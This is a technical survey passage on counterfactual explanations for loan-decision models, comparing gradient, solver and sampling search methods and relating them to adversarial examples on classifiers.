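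Counts, such as the number of offences or missed payments, aren't continuous. Suppose a search finds that an applicant would have got the loan with 2.4 missed payments instead of 4. If more missed payments always lower the score, then 2 is a valid answer and 3 is not. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 2 here, but it would turn 2.6 into 3, and the bank would refuse the applicant again. Whichever way the bank rounds, it has to run the model again on the rounded input.

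### Sampling categories with a gradient

*Gumbel-softmax* sampling avoids relaxing the category directly. The search adjusts a preference a_j for each category j, and a random draw turns the preferences into a choice. The draw adds noise g_j = −log(−log u_j) to each preference, where u_j is a random number between 0 and 1, and takes the category with the largest total. This gives each category a probability proportional to exp(a_j). Taking the largest is a jump, though, so it has no useful gradient. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with shares

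z_j = exp((a_j + g_j)/τ) / Σₖ exp((a_k + g_k)/τ),

which change smoothly with the preferences. The *temperature* τ controls how close the shares are to 0 and 1. If the totals for two categories are 1.0 and 0.6, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 0.60 and 0.40, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.98 and 0.02.

A low temperature therefore gives nearly valid categories, but most draws have a tiny gradient and a few have a very large one. Searches usually start with a high temperature and lower it. In one variant, the software runs the model on the drawn category and uses the smooth shares only to compute the gradient. The model then scores only possible applicants, although the gradient is an approximation. The randomness also lets the search try categories that a deterministic search would never reach, but results can differ from run to run.

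### Words

The same difficulty arises with language models, which have far more categories. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and replaces each with an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training. The model's output has a gradient with respect to these numbers. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film was dull" negative, and someone wants the smallest edit that would make it positive. A gradient step can shift the embedding of "dull" until the label changes, but the new embedding will almost certainly match no word. The nearest real word may still be "dull", and rounding to it would restore the original review.

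The gradient can still help to choose which words to try. If e is the embedding of the current word, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement and g is the gradient of the score with respect to e, then g·(e′ − e) estimates how much the swap would change the score. The program can rank the vocabulary by this estimate and run the model on the best few candidates. The estimate is rough because it is reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and a swap from "dull" to "superb" is a large one. Some of the candidates will also make no sense in the sentence.

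Inserting a word is even harder, because there is no embedding at that position with respect to which to compute a gradient. A program can insert a placeholder and then search for a word to replace it, but it has to decide where to put the placeholder. The 2017 method therefore has no direct way to add words to a document, a limitation that Wachter and colleagues pointed out in Martens and Provost's word-deletion explanations.

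### How much tabular prediction still uses trees

Credit decisions, like many others that call for an explanation, are mostly based on tables of customer data. For years, boosted trees were the most accurate models for such tables, so a method that required gradients could not be applied to the models that many organisations had most reason to use. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for tabular foundation models, still calls boosted trees the de facto standard in both research and production, though it does not count the models in use.

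This has changed, at least on accuracy. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. It measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764, and the best tree-based method, the boosting program CatBoost, averaged 0.750. Foundation models took the top four places. The advantage was larger with little data. TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677 with 750 records, compared with 0.763 and 0.754 with 30,000.

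Prior Labs reports that the TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first on seven benchmarks. On one of them, carefully tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still did best on the largest tables and on predictions for later periods or groups not covered by the training data. Both kinds of model have gradients, so a lender that wants the most accurate model no longer has to choose one whose gradient is zero.

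Benchmark accuracy doesn't determine which models lenders use, however. Baesens and colleagues describe boosted trees as the standard solution for highly accurate scorecards, but add in a footnote that only linear models could claim to be the industry standard. They also found that TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets. This would matter to a bank that uses the estimates to set aside capital, although recalibration might correct it. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail banking customers, used the boosting program XGBoost partly because it handles missing data and trains quickly on ordinary processors. Trees may be used even where a foundation model is more accurate. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) deals with distilling these networks into boosted trees, which means training the trees to reproduce the networks' predictions, so that the predictions can be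 made without specialised chips. Because the distilled model consists of trees, its gradient is again zero.

The restriction to models with useful gradients is therefore less limiting than it was in 2017 for a bank that is choosing a new model and can hold the weights itself, but just as limiting for a bank that already runs boosted trees. If the second bank moves to a hosted foundation model, its predictions may improve, but it still won't have a gradient to explain them with.

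## Searching when the model gives no useful gradient

A bank that runs a random forest or boosted trees can still search for counterfactuals. It can build a smooth copy of the trees and follow the copy's gradient, use a solver to search the trees exactly, or try many inputs. Someone who can only query the model can also try many inputs, or estimate the gradient from the scores it returns. These methods differ in how much access they need and in whether they guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one.

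### A smooth copy of the trees

FOCUS, the method of Lucic, Oosterhuis, Haned and de Rijke, keeps the structure of the trees and softens every split. At a split on income with threshold θ, the real tree sends an applicant with income x to the upper branch if x is above θ, and otherwise to the lower one. The copy sends her partly down both. The share that goes to the upper branch is

a(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x − θ))),

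and the remaining 1 − a(x) goes to the lower branch. This is the sigmoid function again, and σ sets how steeply it rises around the threshold. The share that reaches a leaf is the product of the shares at the splits on the way there. The tree's smoothed output is the average of its leaves' outputs, weighted by these shares.

An ensemble picks the class with the largest total vote, which is another jump. FOCUS replaces it with a softmax. If Tₘ(y | x) is the smoothed output of tree m for class y, and ωₘ is that tree's weight, the copy's probability for class y is

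f̃(y | x) = exp(τ·Σₘ ωₘTₘ(y | x)) / Σ_c exp(τ·Σₘ ωₘTₘ(c | x)),

where c runs over all the classes. A larger τ makes the winning class win more clearly. (In Gumbel-softmax, τ divides instead of multiplying, so there a smaller value does this.) As σ and τ grow without limit, the copy becomes identical to the real model.

The loss uses both models. If y is the refusal that the applicant wants to change, it is

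λ · [1 if the real model still assigns x′ to y, otherwise 0] · f̃(y | x′) + d(x, x′).

(Lucic and colleagues weight the distance term, so their β is 1/λ.) While the real model refuses x′, the search lowers the copy's probability of refusal. Once the real model approves x′, the first term becomes zero, and the search reduces the distance by moving x′ back towards the applicant's data. The search therefore stays near the real decision boundary, and the program can keep the approved point closest to the applicant's data. In the experiments, the average distance rose until the search had found a counterfactual for every input, and then fell.

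Without the check on the real model, the search would use the wrong boundary. Suppose a tree has one split, at £40,000, with a score of 0.2 below it and 0.7 above, and the bank lends at 0.5. With σ = 0.1 and income in thousands of pounds, the copy's score reaches 0.5 at about £44,050, so a search that relied on the copy alone would give the applicant a target income about £4,000 too high. If the two scores were 0.4 and 0.9, the copy would reach 0.5 at about £26,100, and an applicant who earns £30,000 would wrongly appear to qualify already. The real tree's gradient is zero, so it can't guide the search, but running the tree once is enough to check its decision.

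A steeper sigmoid would bring the two boundaries together, but it would also flatten the copy, leaving it with almost no gradient, like the step itself. For the applicant at £30,000, a σ of 0.1 sends a share of 0.27 to the upper branch, and this share grows by 0.020 for each extra £1,000. With a σ of 1, the share and its slope are both about 0.00005. If the MAD of income is £8,000, another £1,000 adds 0.125 to the distance. In the tree with scores of 0.2 and 0.7, ignoring the softmax, the search then starts to raise her income only if λ is above about 13 for a σ of 0.1, or about 5,500 for a σ of 1. One could start with a small σ and raise it during the search, but Lucic and colleagues tuned a fixed value for each experiment.

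They tested FOCUS on data about wine quality, credit, reoffending and online shopping, after removing all categorical features. For each dataset they trained a single decision tree, a random forest and a set of boosted trees. FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every input in all 42 combinations of model and distance. However, they had chosen its settings partly by whether every input got a valid counterfactual, so this result shows only that such settings existed. A bank that fixed σ, τ and λ in advance might get no valid counterfactual for some inputs.

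In 36 of the combinations, the competing method was Feature Tweaking, which Tolomei and colleagues published in 2017. It searches each tree separately for leaves that give the desired class, then changes the input just enough to reach one of them. The ensemble as a whole may still not give the desired class. Suppose three trees vote on a loan. One requires an income above £40,000, one requires more than five years in the job, and one requires debts below £10,000. If an applicant fails all three tests, Feature Tweaking proposes three alternative changes, each of which wins only one of the two votes she needs.

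FOCUS had the smaller mean distance in 20 of the 36 combinations and the larger in 8, and the other 8 showed no significant difference. Eleven of the 20 used the cosine distance, which measures whether the features keep their proportions to one another. With the sum of absolute changes, the closest of the three distances to Wachter and colleagues' choice, each method did better in three of the twelve combinations. Six of the eight combinations where FOCUS did worse used single trees, where changing the tree's vote changes the decision, so Feature Tweaking's main weakness does not apply.

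The six remaining combinations compared FOCUS with DACE, which uses a solver. DACE ran on only 6 of the 12 models because the others were too large for the free version of its solver, a limit of the licence more than of the method. On those six, it returned counterfactuals for between 10% and 45% of the inputs. For these inputs, FOCUS's counterfactuals were significantly closer to the originals in five cases out of six, but the comparison measured only distance, while DACE also penalises counterfactuals that look like outliers.

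Lucic and colleagues also measured how often the copy and the real model chose the same class. The share ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, and the disagreements are another reason to check every result on the real model.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

Anyone who can submit inputs and read precise scores can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. With eₖ for a change of one unit in feature k alone, the usual estimate is

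∂f/∂xₖ ≈ [f(x + ε·eₖ) − f(x − ε·eₖ)] / 2ε.

If an interface converts the logit from the bank's two-feature formula to a probability, the applicant's logit of −1.1 becomes 0.2497. With £1,000 more income, her probability is 0.2592, and with £1,000 less it is 0.2405. Half the difference between these last two probabilities is 0.0094 per £1,000, which matches the exact slope to four decimal places. The search can use this estimate just as it would use a slope from backpropagation.

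If the interface rounds its answers, a small ε can make the estimate zero. With whole percentages, a change of £1,000 either way returns 26% and 24%, and the estimate is about right, but a change of £100 returns 25% both times, and the estimate is zero. If ε is too large, the estimate averages over a curved part of the model and may be wrong at the point being searched. Alibi lets the user set a different ε for each feature, which is sensible when one feature is an income and another a number of years.

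Estimating the gradient takes two model calls per feature at every step. With 20 features, that is 40 calls per step, so Alibi's full schedule of 1,000 steps for each of 10 values of λ could use 400,000 calls. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives a figure of 1,568 calls per step for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. These calls run quickly on the bank's own computer, which can score thousands of inputs together, but they are expensive if an outside company charges for each one.

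Calling the model more times doesn't help where its output is flat. Seldon's *CF*, the page on this method in Alibi's documentation, describes the method as working on "fully black-box models", meaning any function that takes and returns arrays, so the program will accept a random forest. But if the applicant earns £30,000 and the forest splits at £40,000, the scores just above and just below her income are the same, and the estimated gradient is zero. An ε of £11,000 would reach across the split, but the user would have to guess a suitable width for every feature.

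A wide ε works on a forest with many closely spaced splits. In the earlier example of a hundred trees with thresholds £100 apart between £40,000 and £50,000, an ε of £1,000 at an income of £45,000 crosses 20 thresholds and gives the correct overall slope of 0.05. At £30,000 it crosses none and gives a slope of zero. The method is therefore reliable for a smooth model behind an interface, but for trees it works only at some inputs. It fails for the same reason when the interface returns only decisions.

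Van Looveren and Klaise need only one model call per step because they drop the prediction loss. They choose a *prototype*, which is either a nearby training example that the model puts in another class or an average of several such examples in a compressed form. The search moves towards the prototype and calls the model only to check whether the class has changed. Since the prototype sets the direction, the search works even where the model's output is flat. However, the line towards a typical approved customer may cross the decision boundary far from the point on it nearest to the applicant.

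Another option is to use the queries to train a small substitute model near the applicant and then use the substitute's gradient. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* does this for an ensemble that it can only query. Its method needed fewer queries than two rival methods, Argument and BetaRCE, counting those made during training and search but not those made when the finished method is applied. More queries soon stopped improving validity, which suggests that a rough approximation of the local boundary is often enough.

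### Exact search

Trees have no useful gradient because their output is constant over whole regions, but this also makes an exact search possible. Suppose an ensemble splits income at £35,000, £40,000 and £50,000, and years in the job at 3 and 5. These thresholds divide the possible applicants into 4 × 3 = 12 boxes, and every applicant in a box gets the same score. The search finds the nearest point in each box that gets the loan, which is easy to work out, and the closest of these points is the nearest counterfactual. For an applicant with £30,000 and two years in the job, the nearest point in the box with incomes from £40,000 to £50,000 and three to five years is just past £40,000 and three years. With MADs of £8,000 and three years, its distance is about 10/8 + 1/3, or 1.58.

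With 20 features and 10 thresholds on each, there are 11²⁰ boxes, or more than 10²⁰, so no program can try them all. A solver rules out most of them without checking each one. After finding a counterfactual at a distance of 1.58, it can discard every box with an income above £50,000, because that change alone is a distance of 20/8 = 2.5. If it repeats this until no nearer box can remain, it has proved that its answer is the nearest. If it runs out of time first, it may still have a useful bound. Suppose its best counterfactual has a distance of 1.8 and it has ruled out everything below 1.5. The bank then knows that this counterfactual is at most 20% farther away than the nearest one.

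*Integer programming* expresses the problem as a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a tree ensemble, each leaf of each tree has a variable z that is 1 if the altered applicant lands in that leaf and 0 if not. The constraints require exactly one leaf per tree, feature values that agree with the path to every chosen leaf, and a total score above the bank's threshold. Among the inputs that meet these constraints, the solver finds the one closest to the original. OCEAN, the method in Parmentier and Vidal's *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021), works this way.

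In 2019, Russell used integer programming for linear classifiers. These have a gradient, but integer programming let him handle categories properly. In the earlier housing example, a solver that allows only 0 or 1 in the housing columns would find the extra 5.5 years in the job without a separate run for each category.

MACE, a method from 2020, uses a logic solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance, then repeats the check with shorter or longer distances to narrow down how far away the nearest one is. In a *MaxSAT* solver, some statements must hold and others carry a penalty if they fail. The required statements encode the tree structure and the desired decision, and the others keep each feature at its original value, so the solution with the smallest total penalty is the nearest counterfactual.

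Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared these methods with their own, CPCF. It uses *constraint programming*, in which each variable has a short list of possible values and the solver repeatedly removes values that conflict with the rules. CPCF represents an income by the number of the interval it falls in, which loses nothing because the trees treat all incomes in an interval alike. They tested the methods on ten datasets, using ensembles of 100 trees, each up to five splits deep, with a limit of 900 seconds per search.

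CPCF and OCEAN both proved their answer optimal in over 99% of searches. On random forests whose trees contribute probabilities, CPCF's median time per dataset was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, and OCEAN's was between 5.8 and 61.9 seconds. These times include setting up the problem, which accounted for most of the difference. MaxSAT was fastest on forests in which each tree votes for one class, but it lost this advantage when the trees gave probabilities. MACE came first in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

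These running times weaken an earlier argument for approximate methods. Lučić's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), motivates FOCUS partly on the grounds that integer programming "can be extremely computationally intensive". That is still true for large ensembles, but a bank writing to a refused applicant can easily wait a few seconds.

Fairness is another argument for exactness. Khouna and colleagues point out that approximate methods for tree ensembles, among which they include FOCUS, regularly overshoot the nearest counterfactual, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. The errors can be uneven, so that of two applicants equally close to approval, one hears that she needs £2,000 more and the other that he needs £20,000. This is a strong argument because neither applicant can detect the error.

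A bank that has to explain many decisions by the same model can do most of the computation once. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) compress the ensemble into a list of boxes, each with its decision, and store them so that a program can find the nearest box with a different decision without checking the whole list. Each answer still comes with a proof. The bank has to repeat the preparation whenever it retrains the model.

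An exact search needs the whole model, including every threshold and leaf value, and the solver must be able to represent it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the task as straightforward for linear models and computationally hard for deep networks and large tree ensembles. A solver can in principle handle a network of rectified linear units, because each unit is either on or off. But 40 units allow up to 2⁴⁰ on/off patterns, or about a trillion, and a modern network has far more units.

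The nearest point of a box lies on its edge, so an exact counterfactual might be an income of one penny over £40,000. The solvers add a small margin so that a rounding error doesn't put the point on the wrong side, but an applicant who follows such advice and falls a few pounds short is refused again. The proof also holds only for the distance the solver was given. If that distance is a poor guide to what the applicant would find easy, the nearest counterfactual may not be the easiest one for her to reach.

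### Sampling and genetic search

A search can test inputs on the model without a gradient or any knowledge of how the model works. The crudest version draws random inputs, keeps those that get the desired decision and returns the one closest to the applicant. Growing Spheres draws random inputs at increasing distances from the applicant. Genetic search, which Mannino and Koushik used in 2000, can score candidates on criteria such as their distance from the applicant and the number of changed features. DiCE, software by Mothilal and colleagues, has a genetic mode that keeps the best half of the candidates in each generation. It also has a random mode and a mode that looks up the closest training examples with the desired outcome.

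*Bisection* makes better use of each call. The search starts with the applicant at £30,000, whom the one-split tree refuses, and a customer at £60,000, whom it approves. The tree approves the midpoint, £45,000, so the threshold lies below it. The next midpoints are £37,500 (refused), £41,250 (approved) and £39,375 (refused). After ten calls, the search has located the £40,000 threshold to within £30. Bisection needs only the model's decisions, so it works even when the score is flat.

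*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) applies bisection to thousands of random pairs of people from opposite classes, then returns the boundary point closest to the person in question. Each pair takes about ten model calls, so finding 10,000 boundary points takes about 100,000, but the bank can store the points and reuse them for other applicants. On a small dataset with two features, the average distance to the returned point was 1.53, almost the same as the 1.51 for Alibi's gradient search on the same neural network. With 20 features, it was 2.20, compared with 0.89 for the gradient search.

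This is expected, because a line between two random people changes every feature at once, and in 20 dimensions even thousands of such lines are unlikely to cross the boundary near its closest point. Gradient search has a direction to follow from the first step. It is therefore preferable where a useful gradient exists, and bisection is a substitute where one doesn't.

Guerrero and Rojas try to save queries by choosing each one carefully. Their method, ACE, starts with about 30 inputs and fits a *Gaussian process* to the decisions, a statistical model that predicts the outcome for every untried input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. ACE then picks the input with the largest expected improvement over the best found so far, queries the real model there, updates the fit and repeats. They compared ACE on random forests with Growing Spheres, a genetic method called MOC, and BayCon,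 which also uses a fitted model to guide its sampling. The table gives the average number of queries for 100 people or cases per dataset, followed by the average distance in standard deviations.

| Data | ACE | BayCon | MOC | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 72 (2.46) | 1,239 (2.04) | 1,753 (2.09) | 27,463 (3.20) |
| Breast cancer | 67 (2.45) | 2,045 (2.42) | 890 (3.36) | 36,803 (2.62) |
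| Software defects | 57 (4.05) | 3,730 (2.57) | 1,104 (11.87) | 79,763 (9.59) |
| Blood donation | 63 (1.83) | 1,091 (0.82) | 504 (1.80) | 30,633 (0.65) |

ACE used far fewer queries every time, but its counterfactuals were farther from the original inputs. On the blood data they were more than twice as far away as BayCon's, though Guerrero and Rojas call BayCon's "marginally" better. In a separate test on numerical data, their results show that both ACE and Growing Spheres produced valid counterfactuals in all 800 runs, although they write that only ACE did.

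Growing Spheres took about 0.01 seconds per search in the 2021 benchmark, so a bank with its own model has little reason to worry about 30,000 calls. But 70 calls may be the only practical choice for a regulator who pays per call or has a daily limit. The reduction in calls is greatest when there are many features. ACE turned an image of a handwritten 8 into one that a network classified as a 9 after 59 calls, while estimating a single gradient for an image of that size takes 1,568. That was only one image, though, and ACE drew its starting point from a compressed version of the data.

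Searches need the fewest queries when the changes they can propose are restricted. *PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic program to list the permitted changes to a person's education, occupation and working hours, then runs the model on those candidates. The search needed an average of about five queries to find a change that worked. But it succeeded for only 24% of the 1,000 people tested, because the rules left an average of about 57 candidates per person. With looser rules and about 925 candidates, the success rate rose to 83%.

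Random sampling under the same rules did just as well as the logic program on the small sets. On the largest ones, sampling a fixed 80 candidates succeeded for 76% of people. So the rules account for most of the result, and systematic search improves the success rate only when there are too many candidates to sample. Even on a small set, though, if the systematic search has tried every permitted change and none works, the bank knows that the person has no permitted way to get a different decision, which a failed random search can't show.

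### Choosing a method

An exact solver is now the natural first choice for a bank with a tree ensemble of moderate size. FOCUS remains useful when the ensemble is too large for the solver, or when the bank wants to use an unusual differentiable distance that the solver can't handle.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth copy (FOCUS) | Every split and leaf value | A valid result if it finds one, but perhaps not the nearest | Tuning of σ, τ and λ |
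| Gradient from queries | Precise scores from a smooth model | The same as an ordinary gradient search | Two calls per feature per step |
| Exact solver | The whole model, in a form the solver can represent | The nearest counterfactual under the chosen distance, or proof that none exists | Seconds to minutes, and sometimes no proof in time |
| Bisection | Decisions, and examples of both outcomes | A point close to the boundary, but perhaps not the nearest | About ten calls per boundary point |
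| Random or genetic search | Decisions, and for some versions scores | None, though any result is easy to check | Hundreds to tens of thousands of calls |
| Guided sampling (ACE) | Decisions | None, though any result is easy to check | Few calls, but sometimes a longer distance |

Outsiders can also use sampling to check a bank's claim to have found the nearest counterfactual. A single query can be enough to refute the claim, though a limited number of queries can't confirm it. If the bank tells an applicant that she needs £15,000 more income, and a journalist finds that the model approves the same application with £9,000 more, the bank's explanation was true, but the increase it gave was at least £6,000 larger than necessary.

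## Why the same search can produce adversarial examples, and what keeps results realistic

The nearest input that changes a decision may never occur in reality. This often does little harm when there are only a few features, such as income and years in a job. With photographs, the search usually finds an unrealistic input, and people who study attacks on image classifiers produce such inputs on purpose. These are called adversarial examples, and Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". It can look exactly like the original picture to a person and still get a different label from the classifier.

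### The formulas side by side

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write their problem and the one from the 2017 paper in the same way:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

Szegedy and colleagues used the Euclidean distance for d, while Wachter and colleagues recommend the MAD-weighted one. A later attack by Carlini and Wagner replaces the constraint with a penalty, as Equation 2 does:

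Equation 2: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Carlini and Wagner: c·ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′), with every feature between 0 and 1.

Here c has the same role as λ, and ℓ is a prediction loss that reaches zero once the classifier gives x′ the label the attacker wants. For a two-class model with logit z, Carlini and Wagner's recommended ℓ is max(0, −2z), a hinge loss without a margin.

DeepFool, another well-known attack, treats the model as linear around the current point and jumps to where that linear approximation reaches zero. If w is the gradient there, the jump is

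δ = −f(x)·w/‖w‖².

DeepFool repeats this step on a curved model until the label changes, but the bank's two-feature formula needs only one step. The applicant scores −1.1, and DeepFool adds £1,294 to her income and 5.18 years to her time in the job. Equation 2 gives the same changes with the squared Euclidean distance and no limit on λ, and so does Carlini and Wagner's loss for any c above about 26. The changes a bank would list to explain its refusal are therefore the same ones a fraudster would make to falsify her form.

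Pawelczyk and colleagues prove this for all linear scores. If the target score is zero, the change that minimises Wachter and colleagues' loss approaches DeepFool's as the weight on the distance, κ, goes to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues' claim that the two changes are equal at a finite weight comes from the algebra mistake mentioned earlier. When ‖w‖² is 2, for example, the change at that weight closes only half the gap to the target.

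The mistake is in their appendix, where they drop a factor of 1/κ while simplifying a matrix inverse. They notice there that the weight can be negative but continue anyway. For the bank's formula, ‖w‖² is 0.0425 and the "optimal" weight is about −0.044. With a negative weight, greater distance lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. The equivalence depends only on the limit, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

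Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on data about income, reoffending and German credit. For each person, they used rank correlation to measure how similarly two methods ranked the changes to the features, with 1 meaning identical rankings. On a neural network for the reoffending data, Wachter and colleagues' method had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.97 with DeepFool. On the income data, the figures were 0.92 and 0.93.

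Correlations this high are unsurprising, because every method in the comparison used the Euclidean distance and could change every feature, including age. With the MAD-weighted distance, the applicant's counterfactual adds 5.5 years and leaves her income unchanged, whereas DeepFool would produce a different result. The experiment confirms that the two fields use the same mathematics, but it doesn't test whether the explanations that Wachter and colleagues recommend look like attacks.

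### Why images are the hard case

Suppose a linear classifier scores a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and has a weight of 0.1, positive or negative, and the score is 1.5 short of the threshold. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.02, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1.57. That is enough to cross the threshold, yet nobody would notice a 2% change in brightness. With two features instead of 784, the same changes would raise the score by only 0.004.

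Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in roughly this way, as many small changes adding up in a nearly linear model. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reviews several rival theories. According to one, linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. According to another, classifiers rely on patterns that really predict the label but that people don't use.

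Wachter and colleagues suggested that the distance was partly responsible, because attacks tend to spread small changes over many features. An absolute distance would avoid this. In the example, it would switch about fifteen pixels between black and white and leave the others unchanged, but the image would still show the same digit, with about fifteen specks on it. Browne and Swift cite an experiment by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to move an image into at least one other class. Such a change is easy to see and as sparse as possible, but it doesn't explain the classification.

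The other reason Wachter and colleagues give is that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". They admit that it is "at least as important" for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as for it to be close, but Equation 2 has no term for this. They wanted more research on what natural images have in common before anyone relied on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

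Browne and Swift object that adversarial images are possible. People have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier. This is a fair objection to the word "possible", but it does little to weaken the idea behind it, because a doctored photograph can exist and still be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

Freiesleben explains why this matters much more for images. Training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel combinations, and the classes lie far apart in that space. The nearest point to a picture of a nine that the classifier labels a seven is therefore very probably unlike any training image, and its label is not trustworthy. Tables of customer data have fewer features, with simpler relations between them, so a short step across the decision boundary is more likely to end near a real customer's data.

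### Misclassification or meaning

Freiesleben draws the line between explanations and attacks in a different place from Browne and Swift. For him, an adversarial example must be an input that the model gets wrong, while a counterfactual may be one it gets right or wrong. To show that the two concepts differ, he imagines a perfect digit classifier. The nearest image to a given three that this classifier would call a nine really is a nine. That image is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it makes no mistakes.

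He adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual should be the closest input that changes the decision, while an attack only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes. If an applicant were shown a slightly more distant input that also changed her gender from female to male, she would naturally conclude that gender affected the decision, even if it had no effect.

Browne and Swift think counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically the same but differ in what the altered features mean to people. A change in income can explain something to people because they understand income, but a change in the redness of one pixel can't, because they don't understand that feature.

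In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Suppose the bank's formula also adds 0.6 for each pet, so that two more pets raise her score from −1.1 to 0.1.

| Altered input | Freiesleben | Browne and Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by £22,000 | Not adversarial if someone with those data would repay | Explains the decision |
| Two more pets | Adversarial if pets have no bearing on repayment | Explains the decision, and gives a reason to distrust the model |
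| A nine with faint noise, labelled seven | Adversarial, because it is still a nine | Explains nothing |
| A nine redrawn as a seven | Not adversarial, because it now is a seven | Explains nothing in terms of pixels |

The pets example shows that an input can be both an attack and an explanation. The bank's engineers would learn from that counterfactual that their model was using a feature it should ignore, and so would a fraudster who saw it. Freiesleben's definitions allow a misclassified counterfactual to be both.

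His account is hard to apply to loans because it needs a true label. Whether someone would repay is a fact about her even if the bank never finds out, so Browne and Swift go too far when they remark that there is no truth outside the decision when a bank's prediction settles who gets credit. But nobody can check whether an imaginary applicant with two extra pets would repay. Freiesleben concedes that the field has no formal definition of misclassification that avoids true labels. He suggests using causal knowledge, so that a change would count as adversarial if it altered the decision through features that don't affect the outcome.

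The redrawn digit is a problem for Browne and Swift because the change as a whole has meaning, though no single pixel does. Anyone can see that the loop of the nine has gone. They propose expressing explanations through the network's internal units. For example, a picture would have been classified as a car if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been at 0.87 instead of 0.32. But they admit that few units respond to only one kind of thing, and mention one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

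Freiesleben's test seems the better definition of an attack, because it gives a sensible answer in all four cases. Browne and Swift identify a separate requirement, that the recipient must understand the change. Neither criterion provides a term to add to the loss. Methods for producing better counterfactuals mostly rely on a third property, resemblance to real data.

### Pulling the search towards real data

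*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) defines a plausible counterfactual as one that could have come from the true distribution of inputs in the desired class. For instance, a plausible approved applicant has a combination of income, age and job history that one might find among people who really qualify. Nobody knows this distribution exactly, so every method needs a stand-in for it.

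The simplest stand-in is a prototype like those of Van Looveren and Klaise, with a penalty on the squared distance to it. Suppose the bank's typical approved customer earns £46,000 and has been in the job for eight years, which is two MADs above the applicant on both features. Without the penalty, her counterfactual is 5.5 more years in the job, while a penalty of weight 1 changes it to about £9,500 more income and 3.1 more years. But the penalty pulls everyone towards the same customer, even if people qualify in several quite different ways, and an average of those ways might not resemble any real customer.

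A *generative model* is more flexible. One common type, the variational autoencoder, consists of two networks. An encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers z, the *latent code*, and a decoder G turns the code back into an input. After training on real data, the decoder produces mostly realistic inputs. REVISE, a method by Joshi and colleagues, runs the gradient search on the code instead of the features:

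minimise over z: λ(f(G(z)) − y′)² + d(x, G(z)).

Backpropagation goes through the classifier and then through the decoder. The search can reach only inputs that the decoder can produce.

For example, suppose that every past customer earned £24,000 plus £3,000 for each year in the job. The number of years is then enough to encode a customer. The applicant, with £30,000 and two years, fits the pattern. If she moves along it, her score reaches zero at 5.14 years and an income of about £39,400. The counterfactual is £9,400 more income and 3.1 more years, at a distance of 2.23 MADs, compared with 1.83 for 5.5 more years alone. It is farther away because the nearest point doesn't fit the pattern. This doesn't show whether she would find it more helpful.

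C-CHVAE, by Pawelczyk and others, also uses an autoencoder but needs no gradient. It samples random codes near the applicant's and widens the range until one decodes to an input that receives a different decision. It leaves protected features out of the code and holds them fixed.

A realistic result can still be an attack, because attackers can search latent codes too, and a forger also wants an application that looks ordinary. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE with an attack by Zhao and colleagues that produces "natural" adversarial examples. The two methods solve the same problem when they use the same generative model and no features are protected. In the experiments, the changes they made had rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00, while C-CHVAE's correlations with the two gradient attacks were between 0.63 and 0.86.

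### When the generative model supplies the explanation

Altmeyer and colleagues raise a serious objection to these methods. An explanation that uses a second model of realistic inputs depends on that model as well as on the classifier. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a nine into a seven. The original method returned a picture almost indistinguishable from the nine. A second method, by Schut and colleagues, relies on the classifier's confidence and returned something that looked adversarial. REVISE returned a much more convincing seven. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a seven, so all three were valid. The convincing one may reflect what REVISE's autoencoder had learnt about sevens more than what the classifier had learnt.

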